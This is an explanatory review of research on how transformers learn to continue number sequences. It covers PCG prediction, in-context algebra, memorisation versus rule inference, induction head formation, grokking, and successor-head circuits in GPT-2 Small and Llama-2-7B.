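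The best network reached 100% accuracy with a modulus of 2³², but only one run in five reached that level and stayed there. In the best of five runs at each size, the number of terms needed to reach 100% grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so squaring the modulus from 2¹⁶ to 2³² multiplies the required terms by about 16. The arithmetic solution needs three terms at either size. Accuracy also rose more slowly for multipliers that mathematicians had selected to make the output look more random.

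To test unfamiliar moduli of up to 2¹⁶, the researchers trained a six-layer network with about 76 million parameters on 4.2 million sequences. They measured how many terms it needed to reach 60% accuracy, a much lower threshold than before. That number again grew slowly, with an exponent between 0.24 and 0.33. The network did better when the modulus and the base used to write the numbers were powers of the same prime, which is two for base 256 and three for base 243. Digits in a matching base show the repeating parts of the sequence directly, so the network has less to infer.

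### Generators that hide their state

In all these experiments, the prompt shows every number the recurrence produces. A later paper by two of the same researchers, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), studies several versions of permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number and output only part of the result. As a scaled-down example of one version, suppose the recurrence has reached the 8-digit binary number 10110110.

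1. The top two digits, 10, mean 2 and set the size of a later rotation.
2. Compare the two halves, 1011 and 0110, digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ. This gives 1101.
3. Rotate the result two places to the right, so that digits leaving one end return at the other. The output is 0111, or 7.

The prompt contains only the 7, which other hidden numbers would also have produced. The recurrence still runs on the hidden numbers, so neighbouring outputs no longer differ by a simple rule.

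Tao and Barkeshli trained four-layer transformers with eight heads per layer on generators with 16-digit binary hidden numbers and 8-digit binary outputs. After seeing 128 terms, the networks almost always predicted the next one correctly, even with multipliers and increments absent from training. A single network trained on several kinds of generator together needed more context but exceeded 90% accuracy on all of them after 512 terms. When the researchers used a plain recurrence and showed only the top binary digit of each number, a network predicted that digit with 95% accuracy at the 256th term, compared with 50% for guessing.

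The number of terms needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 terms at 2¹⁶ and 1,024 at 2²². This grows much faster than the fourth root for plain generators, though the exponent falls from a half to about a third if success is instead defined as a fixed multiple of chance accuracy. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that about five outputs contain enough information to identify the generator, but finding it by trying every possibility at 2²² would take around 10¹⁷ operations. The transformer does not run such a search, and the extra terms partly make up for that.

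This is far from a practical attack. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library, belongs to the same family and has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the square-root law held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ terms. Training was difficult even at 2²⁰, where a network trained from random weights predicted the 640th term correctly only 4% of the time. A network that started from weights trained at 2¹⁸, with a few easier sequences mixed in at first, was right 97% of the time.

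Less is known about how these networks work. Their accuracy still rose in steps at powers of two, which suggests that the networks exploit repeating digits. In one network, the embeddings of 15, 30, 60 and 120 fell into the same cluster. These numbers are rotations of one another in binary (00001111, 00011110, 00111100 and 01111000), and the generator's last operation is a rotation. This evidence is correlational, and the four directions with the clearest structure account for only about 15% of the variation in the embeddings. Removing individual attention heads showed that some matter more for one kind of generator than for another. Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

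### Symbols with no fixed value

These networks rely heavily on their numerical embeddings. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed that support by changing what each symbol stands for from one sequence to the next.

Each sequence lists the results of combining pairs of elements from a group, a set in which any two elements combine, according to certain laws, to give an element of the set. One example is addition modulo n. Another is the group of rotations and reflections of a polygon, where the order of the two elements can matter. In a sequence based on addition modulo 3, k might stand for 0, b for 1 and f for 2. The prompt might then contain bb = f and bk = b, and end with "bf =", which the model must complete with k. The letters' meanings can change between sequences, so b could stand for 0 in the next one.

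The main network had four layers and eight heads per layer, and read up to 200 such equations written with 16 symbols. It was almost always right by the end of a long prompt, even when the prompt had not already shown the equation or its reverse. It also did almost perfectly on eight-element groups that were absent from training.

Todd and colleagues identified several methods, starting with copying. If the prompt already contains bf = k, the network can repeat the k when bf appears again, and one head in the last layer did nearly all of the copying. Moving that head's output from a prompt with a copyable answer into a prompt that lacked one raised the probability of the first prompt's answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copied the answer from the reversed equation fb = k, although less strongly. It tended to copy from reversed equations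 even in groups where the order matters, so it could promote a wrong answer.

The network also recognised the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. When a question included the identity, one head raised the probability of both symbols in the question and the copying head lowered the identity's, leaving the other symbol as the answer. The researchers tested this by shifting the network's internal state along the direction that separated identity questions from others. On questions without the identity, the network then gave both symbols equally high scores. Adding a false equation that presented one of them as the identity lowered that symbol's score.

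Elimination solved many of the remaining questions. In a group, combining b with different elements gives different results. In the example, bb = f rules out f as the answer to bf, and bk = b rules out b. Only k is left, which is correct, since 1 + 2 leaves remainder 0 after division by 3. Todd and colleagues looked for two parts of the network's internal state, one for the symbols in the group and one for those the equations rule out. Swapping the first part between prompts changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. This intervention is weaker evidence than patching a head they had found beforehand, because they used training to select the part that would produce the predicted answers.

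The network was much worse at chaining equations, for example using xg = f and then other equations to work out a product it hadn't seen. On questions designed to test this, it was right only about 60% of the time.

None of these methods would help with continuing 2, 4, 6 written in arbitrary symbols, because the network must already have learned the order of the numbers during training.

### Counting for longer than in training

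A network can also apply a rule correctly at the lengths it saw in training but fail on longer sequences. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a counting task. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop symbol. On this task, however, a transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was close to perfect on counts of 100.

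The step is always one, so the network has no rule to infer from the prompt. It could store the successor of every number it encounters, as a lookup table does, and use attention only to find the two endpoints. All the numbers in the task, including those in the long test counts, came from the range 0 to 155. The experiment therefore tests longer runs over familiar numbers, and its success doesn't show that a network could count past the largest number in its vocabulary.

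Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple procedure, which is to read the two endpoints, compare the latest number with the second endpoint, and then either stop or write the next number. This procedure does not depend on the length of the count. But the network generalised to longer counts only when its training examples varied in length. When they were all equally long, it did not generalise at all, presumably because it could rely on a shortcut such as stopping at a fixed position. The researchers also shifted the training examples to different places in the context window to train every position vector.

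The same study found that a network could copy longer lists than it had trained on if every item was different. It failed if the lists contained only two symbols, where matching a single symbol no longer identifies the next one. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program can solve the task at every length. The program must be written in a restricted language designed to mirror a transformer's operations. Most of their evidence is behavioural. They report some signs that the counting networks follow the proposed procedure, but they offer the conjecture as a way to predict the tasks on which transformers will generalise, and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

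## What makes a model memorise its sequences or infer the rule?

A network can often reach the same loss on its training data by memorising the sequences or by inferring the rule. Researchers test which solution training favours by changing one factor at a time: the number of distinct tasks, how often items repeat within a prompt, how common each token is, network size, or training length.

### The number of tasks

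He, Doshi and colleagues, in *Learning to grok* (2024), trained transformers on functions of the form

z = a·x + b·y (mod 29).

Each pair (a, b) is a separate task, so there are 29² = 841 tasks. A prompt lists up to 32 examples of one task as triples x, y, z, and the network has to predict each z without being given a or b. If a and b are both 6, the prompt might begin 4, 21, 5, because 6 × 4 + 6 × 21 = 150, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 29.

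The researchers held some of the tasks out of training and, separately, some of the inputs (x, y). Their six-layer networks ended up in one of four phases, depending on how many tasks and inputs the training data contained.

| Phase | Known task, new input | New task, known input | New task, new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| In-distribution generalisation | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
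| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Training on more inputs helped the networks handle new inputs, and they did better on new tasks when trained on more tasks. The six-layer networks could solve new tasks once their training included at least 256 tasks, about 30% of the total.

A network trained on fewer tasks also uses its prompt, but only to recognise which of its stored tasks the examples come from. He and colleagues argue that as the number of tasks grows, the network can no longer store them all and has to work out a and b, or something equivalent, from the examples. Performance on the training tasks got worse as performance on new tasks improved, which fits this account. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers another explanation,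 that such transitions depend on how quickly a network learns to generalise relative to how quickly it memorises.

A variety of training tasks wasn't enough on its own. He et al. chose their tasks in groups of four, such as (2, 3), (2, 7), (5, 3) and (5, 7), and gave every task an equal share of each batch. When they drew the batches at random instead, the networks couldn't learn any of the tasks. The threshold of 256 tasks therefore applies to training with grouped tasks and balanced batches.

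Variety also affects what a network can copy. In *Birth of a Transformer*, each sequence contained a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed between sequences. When the triggers were the same throughout training, the induction head worked only on those characters, but when each sequence had new triggers, it worked on any repeated character.

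### Repetition within a prompt

A name that appears once on a page will probably appear there again, even if it is rare elsewhere. This clustering is called burstiness. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether burstiness encourages networks to learn from the prompt. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every prompt contained eight drawings, each followed by a number that identified the character, and then a ninth drawing whose number the network had to predict.

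Each character kept the same number throughout training, so a network could memorise the numbers. In bursty prompts, the network could also copy the number from the prompt, because three of the first eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth. Another character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent number would not work.

The researchers ran two tests to find out which method a trained network used. To test in-context learning, they showed it four drawings each of two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. To test in-weights learning, they used the original numbers but left the ninth drawing's character out of the first eight drawings. As the share of bursty prompts in training rose, the 12-layer networks did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test.

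In-context learning also grew stronger as the researchers increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. Using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one strengthened it too. This surprised the researchers, because the variation makes the task harder, but it hindered memorising more than copying.

The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time without attention, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with as many parameters as the transformers.

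### Common and rare tokens

In those experiments, every character was equally common overall, and no network did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal by setting the probability of the kth most common character proportional to 1/k^α, so a larger α gives the most common characters a larger share.

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only to copy. With α = 1, it did well on both tests, although it memorised only the most common characters. If there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of appearances at α = 1. With larger α, copying declined. At α = 2, the top ten would make up about 94% of appearances, so a network that had memorised them would seldom need to copy.

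Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which is the case α = 1. This may help explain why language models can both store facts and learn from a prompt, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value of α may depend on how the network is trained.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found the same effects using random vectors instead of drawings and a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and an MLP to choose the label. Reddy suggests that the network learns both solutions at once but at different speeds. More classes slow down memorising, and more repetition speeds up copying. Whichever solution removes most of the error first leaves little for the other to correct. When α = 1, the network memorises the common classes quickly, but copying still reduces the error on the many rare ones.

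One of Reddy's results seems to conflict with the earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues. Reddy's network always ended up memorising if any of the training prompts lacked the answer, but Chan and colleagues' networks learned to copy even when 10% of prompts were not bursty. In Reddy's set-up, memorising is the only way to get every prompt right, so a network should eventually do it. Chan and colleagues' 12-layer networks may not have trained long enough to reach that point.

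Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, express part of this competition as a formula. In their model, each common token has a usual partner, which the network can memorise. Rare tokens never recur in another sequence, so the network can only copy their partners from the prompt. A two-layer network learns the usual partners first. The gradient that builds the induction head (the signal that tells training how to change those weights) then shrinks to a fraction

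f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the share of prompts that ask about a rare token, and f_v is the share of the remaining prompts in which a common token has an unusual partner. If f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. These are exactly the prompts that memorised partners can't answer.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large. If the two effects multiply, three appearances would raise the fraction in the example from 0.28 to 0.84, making up for most of the loss.

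The proofs assume an idealised network whose token vectors are all at right angles and whose output-value parts don't change. In the experiments, however, a network trained almost normally when only four combinations of its weights could change. Three make up the induction head, and the fourth stores the usual partners.

### Size and depth

If limited capacity forces networks to infer rules, larger networks should be able to memorise more tasks before they switch. The results of He and colleagues partly support this. With 256 training tasks, a two-layer network failed on new tasks, a four-layer network learned to solve them, and a six-layer network did too but lost the ability as training continued. The six-layer result is consistent with extra capacity making memorising easier, but the two-layer failure shows that a network can also be too small to infer the rule well.

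The network's depth also affected its method. Suppose the network sees the example 4, 21, 5 and has to complete 8, 13. Both inputs are twice those in the example (2 × 21 = 42, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 29), so the answer is 2 × 5 = 10. Ratio matching, as He and colleagues call this method, can't complete 6, 27, because 6, 27 isn't a multiple of 4, 21. But if the prompt also contains 2, 6, 19, the network can add the two examples together to get 6, 27 and the answer, 5 + 19 = 24.

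The four-layer networks relied on ratio matching when the prompt contained few examples, and learned to combine examples when it contained about ten or more. The two-layer networks used ratio matching throughout. Apart from (0, 0), the possible inputs fall into 30 groups whose members are multiples of one another. After 31 randomly drawn examples, about 65% of new inputs will belong to a group that has already appeared, so ratio matching alone leaves about a third of the questions unanswered.

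He and colleagues identified these methods by comparing the networks' right and wrong answers with those each method would produce. They also found matching patterns in the networks' internal states, but this evidence is correlational, and they say the deeper networks were much harder to interpret.

A deeper network can also build the same mechanism in more than one way. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a network with three layers and one head per layer can build it in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The first two circuits share a previous-token head, so they helped each other form. The third competed with both because it used the same heads for different purposes.

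It was hard to predict from the starting weights which circuit would win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a weight from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to start large. The researchers suggest that this weight strengthened the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then suppressed the one in layers 1 and 3. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore both copy correctly using different heads.

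### Why induction heads form suddenly

The loss on a copying task often falls slowly for a long time, then drops sharply. Reddy studied what happens before the drop, using prompts that contained eight of 32 possible labels. The network first learned to guess one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raised its accuracy from about 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. At that stage, the first layer spread its attention evenly. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%, just as the first layer began to attend to the previous token and the second layer to the correct label.

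Reddy tested one way the slow stage might prepare the network for the jump. In a reduced model of the induction head, he prevented the second layer from learning to favour labels in general over other tokens, and the jump still occurred.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain why the change is so abrupt. The circuit has to find previous tokens, match the current token against them and copy the result. Each of these three abilities is of little use without the other two, so at first the gradient for each is weak. In a simplified network whose weights all start at zero, the abilities always emerge in reverse order:

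1. **Output.** Before the network has learned where to attend, its attention layers average everything in the prompt. If there are N pairs of items and labels, the correct label contributes roughly 1/N of this average. That is enough for the network to start learning to copy labels, in a time proportional to N.
2. **Matching.** Once copying works, the second layer benefits from attending to the right label. However, it receives only a faint trace of the item that came before each label, because the first layer is still averaging. This step takes a time proportional to N².
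3. **Previous token.** With the other two in place, the first layer gets a strong gradient and quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

The total time the induction head takes to form also grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs in a long prompt should make it about four times as long. The proof tracks only three numbers, one for each ability, but experiments that left all the weights free to change produced very similar curves.

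*Birth of a Transformer* reports the same order in a more realistic, character-level task based on Shakespeare's plays. When the researchers froze the output weights for the first 300 training steps, the attention layers learned nothing, but the output weights could learn the right associations while the attention layers were frozen. Trained normally, the network first learned which characters usually follow each other and formed the induction head later. A standard two-layer network eventually predicted the character after a repeated trigger with 95% accuracy when the triggers varied and over 99% when they were fixed, compared with about 55% for a one-layer network.

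### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million. In these longer runs, accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed that the network had lost an ability.

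All the training prompts in this experiment were bursty, so a network could get every answer right by copying. On Reddy's account, memorising should stop once copying has removed nearly all the error. Singh and colleagues' networks kept memorising, perhaps because even a tiny remaining error can matter over millions of steps.

Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect on how quickly in-context learning faded, but using more characters slowed the fading and raised the peak, perhaps because each character appeared less often. This comparison used two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 of each. Unequal frequencies with α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.

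The researchers saw the same rise and fall when they replaced the drawings with token embeddings from Llama language models. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the fading and may have eliminated it. They ran each experiment from only two random starts, but the two runs behaved similarly.

In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the networks ended up with a hybrid of memorising and copying, rather than memorising alone. They call this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning, and it shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning. In their set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself. It appeared only because the hybrid was slowly developing, and the hybrid then displaced it. Using this account, they found a set-up in which in-context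 learning lasts.

He et al. saw something similar in their six-layer network with 256 tasks, and also suspect competition between circuits. With 512 tasks, the network kept its ability to solve new tasks.

### Grokking

A network can also go from memorising to inferring the rule. When trained on some of the possible sums in modular addition, it can answer all of those correctly while doing no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it suddenly gets the rest right too, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Singh and colleagues describe fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network gives up the more general solution.

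Neel Nanda and several other researchers examined networks that had learned modular addition. As He and colleagues summarise this work, the networks had learned to represent whole numbers by Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of angles proportional to the number. These features turn addition into the rotation of a clock hand. On a 12-hour clock, each number corresponds to 30°, and a network could give each candidate answer c the score

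cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

For 9 + 5, the score is highest when c = 2, because 14 − 2 = 12 and the hand has made exactly one full turn. The network can compute this from the separate angles of a and b using the rule

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B,

together with the matching rule for sines.

With a single speed of rotation, the right answer scores 1, only slightly more than its neighbours 1 and 3, which each score 0.87. A second hand that moves 150° per number raises the right answer's score to 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

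The rule for cosines multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b. The earlier construction for a constant step needed no products, because each term could contribute separately to the logits. Separate contributions can't work for modular addition. For any fixed a, each number is the right answer for exactly one b. If a and b contributed separately, the right answers would have the same average logit as all the answers, so they couldn't always have the highest logit. The same argument applies to 2b − a when the numbers wrap round at an odd modulus, so a constant step is harder to compute there than without wrapping.

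Once a network has memorised its training sums, the loss alone does little to change it. Regularisation can push it towards a general solution, which may need smaller weights than a large table of memorised answers. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that regularisation helps to drive grokking, and in their own experiments it helped to preserve in-context learning. In both cases it favoured the more general solution. The amount of data also matters, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

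### A finite table and an endless supply of sequences

Grokking can occur only when the training data are limited. Addition modulo 113, for example, has 12,769 possible input pairs. If an experimenter trains a network repeatedly on some of these pairs, the network can memorise their sums and still fail on the others. The experimenter can tell when it learns the rule by testing it on the held-out pairs.

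*Birth of a Transformer* trained its network on 512 new sequences of 256 characters at each step and measured accuracy on each batch before training on it. Every training score was therefore also a test score, and the network had no fixed set of sequences to memorise. A sudden improvement in this setting means that the network has learned to do something new, not that it has replaced memorised answers with a rule.

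Even with an endless supply of training sequences, a network can memorise whatever the sequences have in common. The Shakespeare networks, for example, memorised the common pairs of characters. An experimenter could also generate any number of prompts from only eight pairs (a, b), and a network could answer them all by storing the eight pairs. Testing a network on new sequences shows whether it has memorised its training sequences, but to test whether it can infer a rule, we need to use rules that were held out of training.

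### A prediction for constant-step sequences

These experiments used other tasks, so we can only predict from them what would happen with constant-step sequences. If the vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 99, and each training sequence has four terms and a positive step, there are only 1,617 possible sequences.

If every sequence has a step of 2, the network will probably learn a lookup table. If the steps are 2 and 3, it will probably learn to recognise which of the two the prompt contains, as He and colleagues' networks recognised stored tasks. Given 10, 17, it might then answer 19 or 20 instead of 24. If there are also few starting points, it could store the answer to each pair of terms.

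I expect a network trained on many steps and starting points to infer the step and continue sequences whose step was absent from training. It is hard to say how many steps the training data would need to include. The fraction needed was about 30% of the tasks for He and colleagues and about 40% of the sums for Liu and colleagues, but these figures may not apply here.

Limited capacity alone probably wouldn't force the network to infer the step. Among the numbers 0 to 99, there are 2,450 two-term prompts with a positive step whose next term is also in that range. Storing each answer takes about 6.6 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, about 4,500 parameters could store all the answers, and many toy transformers are larger than that.

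An experimenter could vary the number of steps and the size of the network separately. If limited capacity drives the switch to inferring the rule, larger networks should need more steps before they switch. If the speed of learning matters more, the switch should depend less on size. The experimenter should keep testing on held-out steps long after the training loss levels off, because the network could still grok the rule or lose it.

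## How do pretrained language models continue 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6?

A pretrained language model's training text contains 1, 2, 3 in numbered lists, dates, recipes and page numbers. Nobody designed that text to favour one method of continuing the sequence, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it has stored the order of the numbers, calculates the next one, or does some of each.

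### How GPT-2 Small gets from 5 to 6

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Michael Lan, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez looked for the circuits that continue numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. A typical prompt listed Anne as born in 2, Chelsea in 3, Jeremy in 4 and Craig in 5, then ended with "Elizabeth born in", so the right answer was 6. The researchers used only prompts on which the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one, so their results don't measure how often it succeeds.

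The control prompts were scrambled sequences, with something like 8, 1, 4 in place of 1, 2, 3. Mean ablation replaced a component's output with its average over these prompts, which still carries the information that the prompt contains numbers. If the answer gets worse, the component therefore probably contributed information about the numbers' order.

The score is the logit difference between the next term and the last one in the prompt, as a percentage of its value in the intact model. It doesn't compare the next term with later ones, so a head that raised the logits of 6, 7 and 8 equally after a 5 would look as useful as one that raised only the logit of 6.

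Each circuit was found by ablating components one at a time, from the last layer to the first, and removing any that the model could lose while keeping at least 80% of its original score. A sweep from the first layer forward followed, and the process was repeated until a sweep removed nothing. The three circuits overlap but are not interchangeable. The numerals circuit kept 81% of the full model's score on numerals but only 48% on number words, and the months circuit kept 44% on numerals. The numerals circuit scored 114% on months, because pruning can also remove components that work against the right answer.

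The main components have these proposed functions. Each name gives the layer and then the head's number within that layer, both counted from zero. The figures are percentage drops in the score for numerals, number words and months, in that order.

| Component | Proposed job | Removed from the full model | Removed from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.5 | Links items of the same type | 14, 38, 13 | 28, 19, not in the months circuit |
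| Head 4.4 | Links items that are in order | 13, 52, 54 | 33, 34, 73 |
| Head 7.11 | Passes this information to the last position | 47, 62, 47 | 42, 45, 45 |
| Head 9.1 | Attends to the latest item | 9, 30, 44 | 35, 28, 43 |
| MLP 9 | Produces the next item | 71, 84, 84 | Not given |

The two earliest heads responded differently to a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order. Head 1.5 attended from months to earlier months and from numerals to earlier numerals. Head 4.4 did this only for the months, so it seems to detect order as well as type.

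Head 7.11 receives output from both. At most positions it attends to the previous token, but at the end of the prompt it attends to the members of the sequence, especially the recent ones. Head 9.1, which receives output from 4.4 and 7.11, attends almost entirely to the latest member, which is the 5 in the example.

Part of the evidence that MLP 9 then produces the 6 comes from the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into next-token scores partway through the network. After layer 8, the top token for the example was 5, and after layer 9 it was 6. The same switch from the last member to the next occurred in over 99% of the numeral prompts, 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts. But head 9.1 also writes to the residual stream in layer 9, just before the MLP does, so readings taken after each layer can't show whether the head or the MLP caused the switch.

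The ablations indicate that MLP 9 has the larger role, but a large drop in performance doesn't prove that a component calculates the successor. Removing MLP 0 reduced performance by 63% to 96%, yet the researchers suggest that it mainly acts as an extension of the embedding.

A small drop in score can also understate a head's importance. Removing head 9.1 from the full model lowered the numerals score by only 9%, but removing it from the circuit lowered the score by 35%, evidently because other parts of the full model compensate for the loss. Head 0.1 also mattered in all three circuits, but it seems to detect repeated tokens of any kind, and these prompts repeat "born in" in every sentence.

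### Successor heads

Head 9.1 resembles the successor heads that Gould, Ong and colleagues found in several families of language models (*Successor Heads*, 2023). A successor head maps an item in an ordered series to the next item. To test a head on "Monday", Gould and colleagues passed the token's embedding through the model's first MLP, applied the head's output-value circuit as though the head attended only to that token, and converted the result directly into logits. The head passed if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day.

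They repeated this test with the numerals 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the full and abbreviated names of days and months. A head counted as a successor head if it passed the test for more than half of the tokens. Numerals make up about two-thirds of the listed items, so a head could qualify on numerals alone. The researchers found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had none. In Pythia-1.4B, the model they studied most closely, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best.

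This route depends on the head. Predictions read from the state after the first MLP alone gave the successor less than 1% of the time. Instead, they completed common word pairs, such as "time" after "first".

Lan, Torr and Barez used a looser test on GPT-2 Small, in which a head succeeded if the next number was among its top five tokens. Head 9.1 succeeded on 87% of numerals, compared with an average of 3% across all heads. But it did not produce the next month when given a month. Given "August", its top tokens included "eighth" and "ninth", and it was the only head that ever turned a month into the next rank. Perhaps a later component turns the rank back into a month, which would explain why removing the head hurts the months task. Nobody seems to have tested this.

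If one head can handle several series, the vectors it receives may have something in common. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to split each token's vector into one part for its place in the series and another for the kind of series. Combining the place from "second" with the series from "January" should then give "February". The combined vectors decoded to the right token for every held-out pair. The method also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also letters. In informal tests, the place part gave 3 for "triangle" and 7 for "week".

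The successor head was less reliable on these assembled vectors, producing the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. The split therefore captures the tokens' meaning better than it captures the information the head uses.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features that correspond roughly to a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is present in 2, 32 and 172, and also in "twelve", "second" and "February". A classifier trained to read the last digit from numerals gave the right value for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words, months and Roman numerals.

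To test whether the head uses these features, the researchers edited them. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's top ordinal became "eighth". When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, such edits worked for 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of the months.

Edits to a smaller digit usually failed. For numbers in the twenties, the result was often ten too high. Successor heads are biased towards items later in the series than the one they receive, and the ten features don't have this bias, so the head must use other information as well. The features also failed to steer days and letters. Three of the classifier's eight errors were days, and it also got January and December wrong. The features are therefore common to numbers, number words and most months, but not to all ordered lists.

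Gould and colleagues measured how much the head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions on passages from a large text collection. Predicting successors accounted for 38% of the improvement. Much of the rest came from completing acronyms (such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager"), predicting some later item in a series, and copying. On 64 prompts taken from numbered lists, no other head contributed more to the right answer than this one.

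A successor head stores the order of a fixed list, such as the months, and for numbers it behaves like "add 1". Its output depends only on what it attends to, so it will promote "April" after attending to "March" even in a sentence about a shop opening. Other components therefore have to detect that the prompt is a list, and heads such as 1.5 and 4.4 may do this. After 2, 4, 6, a head that adds 1 to the 6 promotes 7 instead of the correct answer, 8.

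### From steps of 1 to steps of 2 in Llama-2-7B

The tests on larger steps in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* used Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The researchers first searched for its circuits with a single backward sweep, using steps of 1 and no surrounding sentences. Three heads stood out:

- **Head 5.25** links members of a sequence only when they are in order, like 4.4 in GPT-2 Small. Removing it lowered the scores on numerals, number words and months by 29%, 21% and 13%.
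- **Head 16.0** has no clear role. Removing it lowered the scores by 27%, 14% and 14%.
- **Head 20.17** attends to the latest member and tends to output its successor, like 9.1. Removing it lowered the scores by 57%, 40% and 27%.

The researchers then removed all the attention heads in each of the three circuits, one circuit at a time, and tested the model on other kinds of prompts, including 2, 4, 6. This table gives the percentage of prompts the model no longer completed correctly. Each kind had 50 prompts, and the last column is an average over 50 random sets of heads.

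| Prompt | Numerals heads removed | Number-word heads removed | Months heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 3 |
| Step of 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Step of 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Step of 10 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Step of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8.2 |
| One-digit addition | 62 | 46 | 92 | 15.6 |
| Two-digit addition | 98 | 100 | 100 | 32.8 |
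| Two-digit subtraction | 96 | 92 | 94 | 20 |

The circuits' heads clearly matter much more than random ones. But each set contains 80 to 90 heads, about 8% of the model's total, and removing them breaks steps of 1 as thoroughly as steps of 2. It also breaks two-digit sums, which have no sequence to continue. The results don't show whether the heads carry the size of the step or do something all these tasks need, such as recognising digits or bringing numbers to the last position.

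The random sets were slightly larger than the circuits, so they were a reasonable control for the number of heads removed. They were a weaker control for general importance, because the pruning had selected heads that the model needed, while the random sets excluded the 16 heads that all three circuits share. The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero here instead of using averages from scrambled prompts, which removed general information along with anything about order.

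The paper doesn't report a test on ordinary prose, which would show whether the ablated model still worked normally. The closest evidence comes from asking the model to list the months of the year. Without the numerals heads, it stopped at June. Without the months heads, it produced a numbered list that repeated some months and jumped from May to August. It could still write month names in a sensible format, but one prompt can't show how much else it had lost. When 86 random heads were removed instead, the model kept the months in order in 47 of 50 trials.

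A more selective test removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, removing them made 37% of the model's previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for three random heads. In one case, the answer changed from May to November. The three heads therefore contribute to some calculations in which the question states the step, but most of the correct answers stayed correct without them.

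When run on sequences with a step of 2, the pruning method kept heads 16.0 and 20.17, and another head, 6.11, was especially important. Head 20.17 attended much as it did with a step of 1. One possible explanation is that it makes several later numbers more likely and another component selects among them. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small did something similar, since its top tokens for 78 were 79, 80 and 81. Under this explanation, removing head 20.17 would worsen performance on every rising sequence, even if the head contained no information about the step.

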